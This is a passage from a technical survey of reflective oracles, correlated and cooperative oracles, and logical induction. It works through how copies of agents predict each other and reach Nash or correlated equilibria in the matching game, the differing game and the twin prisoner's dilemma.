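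The oracle can also randomize between its answers with unequal probabilities. If M's query uses the threshold 0.8 instead, a must be 0.2 by the same argument, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.8.

Scriven's avoider could make every published percentage wrong by changing its behaviour abruptly at 50%. A correct forecast exists for the liar because it receives only the oracle's answer, not the percentage. At exactly 50% that answer is random, so the liar cannot detect that the forecast has reached the value where it would have to change its behaviour.

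### Why such an oracle exists

One oracle has to satisfy the conditions for every program at once. To prove that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues describe an oracle by two infinite tables. The entry query(M, r) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked about M and r. The entry eval(M) is the probability that M outputs 1. A program's description here includes the contents of its memory, so a program that has run for one step counts as a different program with its own entry.

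They then define an update that takes one pair of tables and produces new ones:

- The new query(M, r) is 1 if the old eval(M) is greater than r, and 0 if it is less. If they are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
- The new eval(M) comes from running M for one step. If M halts, the entry is its output. If M takes an ordinary step, the entry is the old eval of the program it turns into. If M tosses a coin, the entry is the average of the old entries for the two possible results, weighted by the coin's bias. If M calls the oracle, the entry is a similar average, and the old query table supplies the weights.

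Because the choice at equality is free, the update maps a pair of tables to a set of pairs. A fixed point is a pair that belongs to the set it maps to. At a fixed point, the oracle's answers agree with the eval table, which must still be shown to be correct. By induction on the number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. If M halts with probability 1, the two bounds converge to the same value as T grows, so eval(M) is the true probability that M outputs 1.

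The fixed point exists by a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, in an infinite-dimensional version that Fallenstein states in *Multibit reflective oracles*. The theorem requires the domain to be nonempty, convex and compact. The set of tables is convex because the average of two tables is again a table, and compact because every entry lies between 0 and 1. The update must send each table to a nonempty, convex, compact set of tables, and its graph must be closed, which means that any limit of valid pairs of old and new tables is also a valid pair.

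The liar shows why the theorem needs both convexity and a closed graph. Its update can be reduced to a single number, a. If the old a is below 1/2, the new one is 1, and if the old a is above 1/2, the new one is 0. The limits at 1/2 are therefore 1 from below and 0 from above, so a closed graph must allow both values there. Neither equals 1/2, so there is still no fixed point. Convexity requires every value between 0 and 1 to be allowed as well, which makes 1/2 a fixed point. Letting the oracle randomize at equality allows all these values, as the theorem requires.

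To complete the closed-graph check, we use the fact that if eval(M) is greater than r in the limit, it is also greater than r from some point in the sequence onwards. Every new query(M, r) from that point on is 1, so their limit is also 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove slightly more than that a reflective oracle exists. They show that however we fix the answers to any chosen set of queries in advance, there is an oracle that gives those answers and is reflective on all other queries.

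A more elementary proof covers finite lists of queries, provided that the programs on the list make only queries that are also on the list, and at most some fixed number B of them. Fallenstein and colleagues turn a list of n queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. The liar needs three players. The main player's probability of choosing 1 stands for a. The main player gets a payoff of 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, the payoff is 1 if a second player chooses 0, and 0 otherwise. A third player plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the second, with payoffs that force the second player to choose 1 with probability a in any equilibrium. The main player's expected payoff from choosing 1 is then 1 − a, so the only equilibrium has a = 1/2. Any method for finding Nash equilibria therefore also finds the oracle's answers to such a list.

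### An agent that makes one call

The oracle can also choose actions. Suppose that an agent outputs 0 or 1, and let W(a) be a program that simulates the world with the agent's output replaced by a. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that runs W(1) and W(0), obtains the utilities u₁ and u₀, and outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

The agent is the program A = O(E, 1/2). E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. In that case the oracle answers 1, and the agent takes action 1. If action 0 is better, the oracle answers 0. If the actions are tied, the oracle may answer either way.

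In the simplest example, action 0 earns the agent $20 and action 1 earns $15. If $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

The agent A follows causal decision theory, because W(a) changes only the agent's own output and leaves the rest of the world unchanged, including any copies. A could not estimate the utilities by running W, because the copies in W would also run W and the regress would return. Instead, A passes the text of E to the oracle and receives one bit. E does run W, but this causes no regress because each copy in W makes one oracle call and halts. The texts of A and E refer to each other, which Kleene's theorem allows.

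### Nash equilibria from oracles, and oracles from Nash equilibria

When several such agents share one world, each agent i has its own program Eᵢ and outputs O(Eᵢ, 1/2). Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' output probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the reflectivity conditions for the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2). In a Nash equilibrium, a player gives positive probability to an action only if no other action has a higher expected payoff. The reflectivity conditions impose the same requirement on each agent's output, because Eᵢ converts expected payoffs into a probability above, below or equal to 1/2.

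So every reflective oracle makes the agents play some Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with two actions per player and rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. We can find such an oracle by fixing its answers to the agents' queries at the equilibrium probabilities and using the stronger existence theorem to fill in its other answers.

jessicata describes the correspondence as one-to-one, but this is true only of the answers to the agents' own queries. The oracle also answers infinitely many questions that have nothing to do with the game, so many oracles can lead to the same equilibrium.

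Fallenstein and colleagues compare their conditions with *self-ratification*, which James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss. An action is self-ratifying if it still has the best effects once the agent accounts for what choosing it reveals. In Matching Pennies against an accurate predictor, a player who decides on heads learns that the opponent will respond to heads, and wishes to switch. The same is true of tails, so only tossing a coin is self-ratifying.

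### The running examples

Two exact copies in a symmetric game use the same program E, so they make the same query. Let p be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Each copy outputs the answer it receives, so p is also the probability that each copy outputs 1.

In the matching game, outputting 1 has an expected payoff of p and outputting 0 has an expected payoff of 1 − p. E therefore outputs 1 with probability (p − (1 − p) + 1)/2, which simplifies to p. If p is above 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty, so p = 1. If p is below 1/2, the oracle must answer 0 with certainty, so p = 0. If p is exactly 1/2, the oracle may randomize, so p = 1/2 is also consistent.

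The differing game swaps the two payoffs, so E outputs 1 with probability 1 − p. E is therefore another version of the liar, and only p = 1/2 is consistent. The copies then differ half the time, so each copy's expected payoff is 1/2.

The twin prisoner's dilemma has payoffs up to 5, so they must be divided by 5 to serve as utilities. E then outputs 1 with probability (4 − p)/10, which is at most 0.4, so the oracle always answers 0 and both copies defect.

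| Game | Probability that E outputs 1 | Consistent values of p | Expected payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | p | 0, 1/2 or 1 | 1, 1/2 or 1 |
| Differing game | 1 − p | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | (4 − p)/10 | 0 | 1 |

These are the symmetric Nash equilibria of the three games, since exact copies that make the same query must have the same p. The defection comes from the decision theory, because the oracle only reports what E will do. Taylor also tried to build an updateless agent on the same oracle. Taylor's digest calls the attempt unsatisfactory because the agent acts as if its decision determines only what its exact copies do.

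Labelled copies have more possibilities, because the copy labelled "first" uses one program, E₁, and the copy labelled "second" uses another, E₂. In the differing game, E₁ outputs 1 with probability 1 − p₂, and E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − p₁. The pair p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0 is consistent, and so are p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1 and p₁ = p₂ = ½. The copies win every time if the oracle happens to give one of the first two pairs of answers. Agents whose programs have slightly different texts do not need labels, because the oracle may answer queries about two programs differently even when the programs do the same thing.

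### Separate calls, separate answers

The payoff of 1/2 in the differing game also depends on different calls to the oracle being independent. Fallenstein and colleagues stipulate this even for calls about the same program and threshold. Kusum still includes the assumption in 2026, specifying that each call uses fresh randomness.

The reflectivity conditions constrain only the probability of a single answer, so they do not imply that the two copies' answers are independent. Suppose the oracle drew one random answer to the query (E, 1/2) and gave it to both copies. Each copy would still output 1 half the time, so the probability p would still meet the conditions. But the copies would always agree, so they would earn 0 in the differing game. In the matching game at p = 1/2, they would earn 1 instead of 1/2.

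One reason to assume that oracle calls are independent is that the probability of each answer then determines everything about the oracle's behaviour. Without independence, the probability that a program outputs 1 might not be well defined. For example, a program could make the same call twice and output 1 if the answers agree. If each answer has probability 1/2, the program would output 1 half the time if the calls were independent, but could output 1 every time if they were not.

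Another reason to make the answers to separate calls independent is that shared answers would let an opponent exploit the agent. Suppose the agent plays Matching Pennies and wins when the pennies match. It outputs O(E, 1/2), while its opponent makes the same call and outputs the opposite of the answer. The only consistent probability is again 1/2, so the agent expects to win half the time. It does if the calls are independent. If both players got the same answer, the agent would lose every round, even though it correctly predicted the probability of each of its opponent's moves.

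With this assumption, the oracle can also answer questions about pairs of outputs. A program that runs both copies and outputs 1 if they match will output 1 with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the oracle is as accurate about this program as about any other. The oracle therefore gives accurate marginal probabilities for all halting programs, and coherent joint probabilities for runs that use separate coin tosses and separate calls. The independence of the calls determines in advance how the runs are related, so the construction does not have to infer it.

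The identity constraint does not apply when the answers are random, because the two copies receive different random bits. When p is 0 or 1, the copies always match, as they should. But the assumption that their random bits differ is wrong for two robots that run the same software with the same random seed. A single run can store an answer and reuse it, as a program does in one of Kusum's proofs, but two runs that cannot communicate cannot share an answer this way. The *mirix stanford report* contains an early attempt to define an oracle counterpart of correlated equilibrium.

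### One fixed point for everyone

In the matching game, there are reflective oracles with p = 0, p = 1/2 and p = 1. All agents call the same oracle, so they all rely on the same fixed point. Wyeth and colleagues write that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point". A suitable mathematical intuition M helped two copies running UDT1 in the same way.

Neither the definition nor the existence proof explains how an oracle selects one equilibrium over another. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not identify one, and the correspondence with Nash equilibria shows that any equilibrium is possible. In the matching game, an oracle that makes the copies toss coins satisfies the definition as well as one that makes them both output 1, although it halves their expected payoff. Wyeth and colleagues criticize classical game theory for not explaining why players should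 learn to play any particular equilibrium. For agents like A, the oracle's answers determine the equilibrium, so what needs explaining is why the oracle gives those answers.

It is therefore a strong assumption that both copies use the same oracle. Suppose each copy had its own, one with p = 1 and the other with p = 0. Each oracle would be reflective if everyone used it. But in the matching game, the copies would never match, even though each would be certain of a match.

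### Computing the oracle in the limit

The existence proof does not show how to build the oracle. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it even seemed possible that the oracle lay beyond the usual hierarchy of uncomputable problems. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce, for each of the oracle's answer probabilities, a sequence of approximations that converges to the true value. They wanted the oracle for Bayesian agents that learn about each other, but the result also applies to agents like A.

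Their program lists all queries in order. At stage k it tests tables that assign an answer probability to each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. For each table, it runs the machines in those queries for k steps and takes their oracle answers from the table. If a machine runs out of time, makes a query that is not in the table, or depends on the part of a probability that the rounding leaves uncertain, the program counts that case as no output. The resulting output probabilities are therefore lower bounds on the true ones. If these lower bounds already violate a reflectivity condition, the table cannot approximate any reflective oracle.

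The program searches for a table that passes, extends it to the next stage, and backtracks when no extension passes. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the program can revise its choice at each stage only finitely many times. The search never runs out of tables, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded versions pass every test. Leike and colleagues take the oracle's existence from the earlier proof, which uses Kakutani's theorem. The tables eventually settle into a sequence that converges to a reflective oracle.

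However, there is no general way to know when a table has settled. Leike and colleagues compare the program to an *anytime algorithm*, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped. That answer is nearly correct if the program has run long enough. The search is also enormous, since ten queries alone allow 1,025¹⁰ possible tables, or more than 10³⁰.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to a guaranteed precision. Suppose one could compute them to within 1/3. Let T be a program that uses this method to estimate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (T, 1/2), then outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T uses no randomness and always halts, so its output is certain, and the oracle must answer the query correctly with certainty. The probability is therefore 0 or 1, and the estimate is close enough to show which.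 But T then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. The liar avoids this contradiction because it receives only one random answer, while T would compute an estimate of the probability itself.

Leike and colleagues show by a similar argument that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle, because it may randomize the answers a program would need to decide whether another program halts.

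A limit-computable oracle is less useful to two copies than the idealized one. If both run the search for the same number of steps, they obtain the same table and so use the same predictions, though these may still be wrong. If one runs longer, its search may have backtracked, and one copy may rely on p = 1 in the matching game while the other relies on p = 0. Leike and colleagues call their results "purely theoretical" but hope that practical methods will follow from them. In conference slides for *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) say that the real world contains no reflective oracles. They expect that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors.

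### An oracle with a time limit

Another way to make the oracle computable is to require accurate answers only about programs that finish quickly. The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why a simple time limit is not enough. Suppose each program has a time limit that depends on the length of its input, and one program is written to find the result of a very long computation. It simulates as many steps as its limit allows. If the computation is not finished, it queries the oracle about what it would output with a much larger limit. That run is also within its own limit, so the oracle must be accurate about it, and it may make the same kind of query again. Each query raises the limit, so the oracle would eventually have to give the correct result of every computation that halts, however long it takes.

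The remedy is to set one limit for the whole chain of programs, based on the length n of the first program's input. The first program and every program it asks about, directly or indirectly, must keep their running times and the lengths of their queries below some bound f(n). Only finitely many queries are that short, so the oracle's answers to them are again an equilibrium of a finite system, and a computer can find one. If a program breaks the limit, the oracle may answer anything.

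Such an oracle would still be powerful. A program can split a long computation that needs little memory into short pieces, each of which queries the oracle about the next. The oracle can also be used to search for solutions to puzzles. Suppose a program guesses a solution with m random bits and outputs 1 if the guess is correct. If a solution exists, the program outputs 1 with probability at least 1/2ᵐ, so one query with a threshold of 1/2ᵐ⁺¹ is enough to determine whether a solution exists.

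This power comes from the oracle, and building the oracle would take far more computation than running the agents that consult it. A computer would have to find an equilibrium among all queries of length up to f(n), and the number of such queries grows exponentially in f(n). Two copies could use a resource-limited oracle to predict each other exactly only if both were tiny compared with the machine that answers their queries.

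The proposal is also only a sketch. Its author spent about two hours on the theorems. A commenter on the post thought the existence proof was likely to work but not yet rigorous, and could not follow the proof of the result about limited memory.

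## Correlation between the runs, 2016 to 2018

Fallenstein and colleagues stipulated that separate calls to a reflective oracle are independent, so the oracle does not work out how two copies' outputs are related. Jessica Taylor then defined an oracle whose answers to different programs can be correlated. Other researchers looked for a principled way to choose among the oracle's fixed points, and for an ordinary algorithm that could learn how two computations are related.

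### One table for all the answers

Taylor's oracle draws all its answers together. For a finite set of programs that provably halt, a *table* O assigns one answer, O(M), to every program M in the set. The oracle is defined by a probability distribution D over tables. It draws one table from D and gives each program its own entry. Entries for different programs can be correlated because they come from the same draw.

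Each program M computes a query, which lists the possible answers and a formula for the value of each. The value can depend on the other programs' entries. An answer is correct under a distribution D over tables if no other answer has a higher expected value. D is *reflective* if, whenever it gives positive probability to the oracle's answer O(M) = a, a is correct under D conditional on O(M) = a.

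To prove that a reflective distribution exists, Taylor considers oracles that draw every entry independently. Kakutani's theorem supplies probabilities for which each possible answer is correct relative to D as a whole. Each answer must also be correct after conditioning on it. Taylor therefore requires that a program's query never depend on the program's own entry. Since the entries are independent, conditioning on that entry leaves the expected values unchanged, and the answer remains correct.

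Reflective distributions also form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two of them is reflective. The original oracles lack this property. In the matching game, p = 0 and p = 1/2 are both consistent, but their average, 1/4, is not. To see why mixing works for tables, suppose a coin toss decides whether the table comes from D₀ or D₁, and a program receives the answer a:

- If only D₀ ever gives a, the table came from D₀, where a is correct.
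- If both can give a, the program's distribution over tables is an average of the two conditional distributions. Since a has the highest expected value under each, it has the highest expected value under the average.

Taylor wanted convexity because the original oracles can change abruptly when the agents' policies change slightly, which makes decision problems involving them hard to analyse.

Suppose each player in a game is represented by a program that queries which action has the highest expected utility, given the other players' entries. The reflective distributions are then exactly the correlated equilibria of the game. Each player's entry is its assigned action, and the reflectivity condition requires that action to be best given what the assignment reveals about the other players' actions. Algorithms can find approximate correlated equilibria in polynomial time, and Taylor conjectured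 that they can also find approximate reflective distributions over a finite set of queries in polynomial time.

### The differing game with a shared table

Let M₁ and M₂ be the programs of two copies with the labels "first" and "second". In the differing game, M₁'s query gives an answer the value 1 if M₂'s entry is different and 0 if it is the same. M₂'s query does the same with M₁'s entry. Consider this distribution over tables:

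| Entry for M₁ | Entry for M₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

If M₁ receives 1, M₂'s entry is certain to be 0, so 1 is the correct answer. The same check works when M₁ receives 0, and for both of M₂'s possible entries. The distribution is therefore reflective, and each copy earns 1 every time, although each outputs 1 only half the time. With the original oracle, copies that each output 1 half the time would earn only 1/2 on average.

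This distribution has t = 0, where t is the probability that both copies output 1. Because reflective distributions match correlated equilibria, every t up to 1/4 is reflective in the differing game, and every t from 1/4 upwards is reflective in the matching game. Separate coin tosses, which give t = 1/4, are reflective in both games, so the definition does not ensure that the copies coordinate well. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, 0 is the only answer that can be correct, and the labelled copies defect.

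The two outputs exactly follow whichever distribution D the oracle uses. An agent that knows D can calculate the marginals and the probability of a match, so it has marginal accuracy and joint coherence.

### Why the copies need labels

The rule that a query may not depend on the program's own entry excludes liars, programs that make any answer they receive incorrect. Suppose a program's query gave the answer 1 a value only when the program's own entry was 0, and the answer 0 a value only when the entry was 1. If the program received 1, the correct answer would be 0, and vice versa. Randomizing cannot help here, because conditioning on the answer leaves no uncertainty about it. The original oracle could answer the liar correctly half the time because its definition compared the answer with an unconditional probability.

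Under this rule, a program cannot make a query about how to respond to its exact copy. Taylor did not discuss this consequence, but it follows from the definition. A table holds one answer per program, so two runs of the same program receive the same answer and always agree, as the identity constraint requires. The copy's output is therefore the program's own entry, and no query may depend on that entry. Copies with labels can make queries about each other only because they count as different programs.

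Without the rule, a query could hold the copy's entry fixed while comparing answers, but exact copies would still have no general method. In the matching game, both 0 and 1 would be correct when given, and in the twin prisoner's dilemma, only 0 would be. In the differing game, neither answer would be correct when given, so no reflective distribution would exist.

Holding the copy's entry fixed is causal reasoning. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* describes an evidential counterpart, in which players' choices do not cause each other but may be correlated in the players' beliefs. Each player maximizes expected utility conditional on its own choice. At t = 5/14, where an EDT agent is indifferent in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the half-and-half distribution meets this condition without being a correlated equilibrium.

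### Letting utilities choose the fixed point

Neither the original oracle nor Taylor's selects one solution when there are several. An early post, *reflective oracles and superationality*, had discussed whether agents with a reflective oracle could do better than a Nash equilibrium. In 2017 Garrabrant, with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, proposed using the agents' utilities to select the oracle. In their series of posts, *Cooperative Oracles*, they look for an oracle whose answers lead to a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, meaning that no other available outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody.

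The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each program cooperates with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability p from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. With independent draws and the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each player's expected payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which rises from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1. A cooperative oracle therefore selects p = 1.

Each player has a rule for how it may respond to the others' probabilities, and an outcome is *fair* to a player if the outcome follows that player's rule. If the rules satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, at least one outcome is fair to everyone. The selection only chooses among fixed points, and the programs still determine which fixed points exist. Agents that play best responses therefore still defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where defection is the only fixed point. In the matching game, the selection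 rules out coin tosses. In the differing game, it helps labelled copies but not exact ones, whose only fixed point is p = 1/2. The oracle's calls remain independent of each other, so a cooperative oracle improves the copies' probabilities without adding correlation between their random answers.

Pareto optimality may also leave several outcomes to choose from. *Cooperative Oracles* gives a case in which the first player always cooperates, and the outcomes fair to both players are all those in which it cooperates. When the second player cooperates, it helps the first but makes itself worse off, so all of these outcomes are Pareto optimal.

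A more serious difficulty is that an oracle answers questions about all programs, and for every program with a utility function there is another with the opposite one. Add to the prisoner's dilemma a jailer who takes no action but wants the prisoners to do badly. Any change that helps both prisoners hurts the jailer, so every outcome is Pareto optimal. *Cooperative Oracles* therefore records which players depend on which others, directly or through a chain. A change is a *stratified Pareto improvement* for a player if:

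- that player gains;
- nobody the player depends on loses;
- nobody who does not depend on the player is affected.

The jailer depends on the prisoners, but they do not depend on the jailer, so the jailer's loss does not block an improvement for them.

With finitely many players, there is always at least one fair outcome that allows no such improvement. You can find one by taking a group whose members depend only on each other, choosing a Pareto-optimal outcome for them, fixing their behaviour and repeating with the remaining players.

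The method can fail with infinitely many players. Suppose there is a player for every integer, and each wants to output 1 as often as possible. Player i must output 1 with half the probability of player i − 1, unless that probability is 0, in which case player i may use any probability. The probability doubles with each step back along the chain, so it cannot stay positive forever without exceeding 1. Either everyone uses 0, or some player is the first to use a positive probability. In both cases, a player using 0 could gain by becoming the first, and this would affect only the players after it, so no outcome is optimal for everyone. The posts also accept limits of optimal outcomes, which restores the existence theorem. In the chain, the accepted outcome is the one in which everyone uses 0.

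One reader objected that dependence should be a matter of degree. Suppose the jailer must give a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰ to one prisoner or the other. Then everyone depends on everyone else, and if the game is still zero-sum, every outcome is optimal again. The reply conceded the point and called better notions of dependence the most interesting direction for future work. The series was to end with a post on that subject, but Garrabrant later wrote that he did not intend to return to the topic and referred readers to a contributor called Diffractor.

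### Why the results do not transfer easily to oracles

The 2017 existence proofs are about outcomes of games, so a further proof is needed that some oracle produces the chosen outcome. Work in 2018 sketched a proof that at least one reflective oracle is optimal for every player in the weaker sense that allows limits. The stronger claim, that an oracle exists for every fair outcome, requires each player's response to vary continuously with the others' probabilities. A best response in Matching Pennies does not, because it switches between heads and tails when the other player's probability of heads crosses 1/2.

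Continuity is hard to avoid because Kakutani's theorem needs each player's set of permitted responses to be convex. One might hope to get such a set from the oracle's freedom to randomize when a probability equals the threshold, but the resulting set need not be convex. Suppose program A tosses a fair coin, and program B asks the oracle whether A outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If the answer is 0, B makes move 3. If the answer is 1, B asks again and makes move 1 after a second 1, or move 2 after a 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, then B's moves have these probabilities:

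| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General formula | a² | a(1 − a) | 1 − a |
| a = 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| a = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the two rows above | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

Move 1 has a probability of 62.5% only if a is about 0.79, but move 2 then has a probability of about 16.6% instead of 12.5%, so no oracle produces the average. This happens in the example because the two calls are independent. If both calls returned the same answer, the probabilities would be a, 0 and 1 − a, which form a convex set.

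Selecting a good fixed point can also be fragile. If one of the two matching players cooperates with a probability 0.01 lower than the other's, with a minimum of 0, mutual defection becomes the only fixed point. A different small change to the programs can make this selection unnecessary. If each player cooperates with probability ε and otherwise matches the other, then p = ε + (1 − ε)p. The only solution is p = 1, as with Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, so any reflective oracle suffices.

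A later post, *Distributed Cooperation*, presents a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the kind a cooperative oracle would select. The post formalizes a result already known at MIRI for two players with two moves each, and extends it to more players and moves.

### A market in statements about programs

Work on oracles assumes correct answers and does not explain how an agent could obtain them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that runs on an ordinary computer, starts without the answers and assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet had time to check. These statements can include "the first run outputs 1", "the second run outputs 1" and "the two outputs are equal", so the algorithm can represent a joint model of two runs.

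The algorithm treats its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so at a probability of 0.3, anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. A slow deductive process publishes more theorems each day. *Traders* are programs that read the prices and place orders. They must be *efficient*, meaning that they compute their strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

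A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. To check this, we value its shares under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems published so far. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficient trader exploit the market, and a *logical inductor* is any computable sequence of prices that satisfies it.

Suppose a share in 1 + 1 = 2 costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 and from then on gains 50 cents on every purchase without further risk, so these prices violate the criterion.

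A trader can also profit from how two statements are related without knowing whether either is true. Suppose the deductive process has shown that at least one of two runs outputs 1, but a share of "the first run outputs 1" costs 20 cents and a share of "the second run outputs 1" costs 30 cents. A trader who buys ten shares of each spends $5 on shares worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves which run outputs 1. The criterion therefore constrains the joint model as well as the marginals.

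Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a logical inductor. Their algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders and uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which the traders cannot profit without limit. This requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), calls the result a partial solution to the problem of reasoning without knowing all the consequences of what one knows.

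### How the market learns that two outputs are equal

The price of each statement converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it at a low price and selling it at a higher one. The limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution. Every theorem has probability 1, every refutable statement has probability 0, and the probabilities of the four possible pairs of outputs add to 1.

An agent that has to act at a finite time needs more than coherence in the limit. The more useful theorems cover sequences of statements that an efficient program can generate, one for each day. If every statement in such a sequence is provable, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

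Suppose two programs face a new problem each day, and let the nth statement be that their outputs on problem n are equal. If the programs halt and agree, running both to the end would prove each statement, but this might take far longer than n days. If the price fell below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents in profit and repeat. It would never risk more than $1, so it would exploit the market. The price must therefore approach $1 before the proofs arrive.

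The programs need not have the same text, and there need not be a general proof that they always agree, so logical induction covers cases where text comparison fails. The two marginals also approach each other, and the probability the market assigns to a mismatch approaches 0. The identity constraint holds in the limit, even while the market's probabilities favor no particular output.

The market can also learn other relationships. Suppose that each output depends on whether some digit of π is even, and that the digit is so far out that no efficient method can predict it. The price of each run outputting 1 then approaches 1/2, and the price t of both doing so depends on how the programs use the digits:

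- If both output 1 when the same digit is even, t approaches 1/2.
- If the second program reverses the first program's rule, t approaches 0.
- If they use different digits, and no efficient method can predict the combination, t approaches 1/4.

A logical inductor thus treats the runs as independent only if that is the best available estimate.

Correct probabilities for individual runs can look very wrong when many runs depend on one computation. Garrabrant and colleagues consider groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements, where all the statements in a group are true if a particular distant digit of π is even and false otherwise. A probability of 1/2 is appropriate for each statement. But if the digit for the fourth group is even, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 statements are true, because the statements within a group are not independent. A forecaster predicting a thousand copies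 of one program would be surprised in the same way.

Two copies may also have had different amounts of time to think, and a limit-computable oracle does not guarantee that their answers agree. A logical inductor's price on day n approaches its expectation of the price on a specified later day. A shorter run therefore expects a longer run to know more, but cannot predict whether the longer run's probability will be above or below its own.

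All these guarantees are asymptotic. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if all its prices on day 23 were replaced with 0, because the criterion ignores any finite number of bad days. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, has poor bounds on how fast it converges and does not make decisions. If two runs meet for a single game on a known date, there is no guarantee that their joint model will be accurate by then.

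### Statements about their own price

The contrary program has a counterpart in this market. For each day n, let χₙ be the statement "on day n, the price of χₙ is below 50 cents". The statement can refer to itself through the logical equivalent of quining. If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and buyers profit. If the price is 50 cents or more, the statement is false and sellers profit.

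Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents. If the statement uses another threshold p between 0 and 1, the price approaches p. A trader that bought everything below the threshold and sold everything above it could make every price unstable, but the rules exclude such abrupt strategies. Each trader has a price at which it stops buying, and the market settles so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can exploit the remaining difference.

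The liar that queries a reflective oracle outputs 1 with probability one half. By contrast, χₙ is either true or false, and anyone who later calculates the day's price precisely enough can tell which. The 50-cent price is therefore not its true probability, but no efficient method can find a consistent bias in such prices.

Suppose two copies of a program both output 1 if the price of χₙ is below 50 cents, and 0 otherwise. Each marginal approaches 1/2, and the price of a mismatch approaches 0. Their joint model fails marginal accuracy on any given day because the outputs are certain, but it satisfies the identity constraint in the limit.

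### When logical inductors play each other

In *Logical Time* (2018), Demski claims that agents based on logical induction "more or less" converge to correlated equilibria when they play each other. An earlier post from the same year, *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, gives the argument in detail. It adapts a proof that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1997 for players who learn from each other's past actions.

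The agents play the same game repeatedly, and each uses a logical inductor to assign probabilities to all the combinations of actions. An agent takes the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, as EDT recommends. In increasingly rare rounds, it explores by trying another action. Exploration keeps the probability of every action above zero, so calculating the conditional expectations never requires dividing zero by zero.

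The proof groups together the days on which an agent's prices were nearly the same. Logical inductors are calibrated, so within each group the combinations of actions occur about as often as the prices imply. Apart from rare exploration, the agent takes an action only on days when that action is a best response to the prices. Suppose that, in the differing game, the first agent outputs 1 on two equally large groups of days. It gives the second agent a 60% chance of outputting 0 on days in one group and a 90% chance on days in the other. Over all these days, the second agent outputs 0 about 75% of the time, and 1 is still the best response to that frequency. So every action is a best response to how the others behave when the agent takes it, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium. Taylor's convexity proof uses the same averaging step.

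The frequencies of play need not converge, so the proof applies to any value that they keep returning to arbitrarily closely. The proof also assumes that, in the limit, an agent's choice is no evidence about what the others will do that day. This assumption is needed because correlated equilibrium holds the other players' actions fixed, whereas these agents condition on their own actions. The two calculations agree only if conditioning doesn't change what an agent expects the others to do.

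The post shows how a large difference in computing power violates this assumption. A weak agent plays Matching Pennies against a strong one that can predict everything the weak agent does except its exploration. The weak agent wins 1 if the pennies differ, a small prize ε if both show heads, and nothing if both show tails. Since it can almost never surprise its opponent, it learns to show heads and collect ε, and the opponent shows heads too. This is neither a Nash nor a correlated equilibrium, because the weak agent would do better with tails if the opponent's choice of heads were fixed.

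Exact copies violate the assumption even more clearly. If their outputs are provably equal, conditioning on one output makes the other nearly certain. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent that models the outputs this way cooperates, which no correlated equilibrium allows. One reader asked whether the assumption can be proved in any non-trivial case, such as for perfectly symmetric players. The post contains no such proof, so its theorem does not cover two copies.

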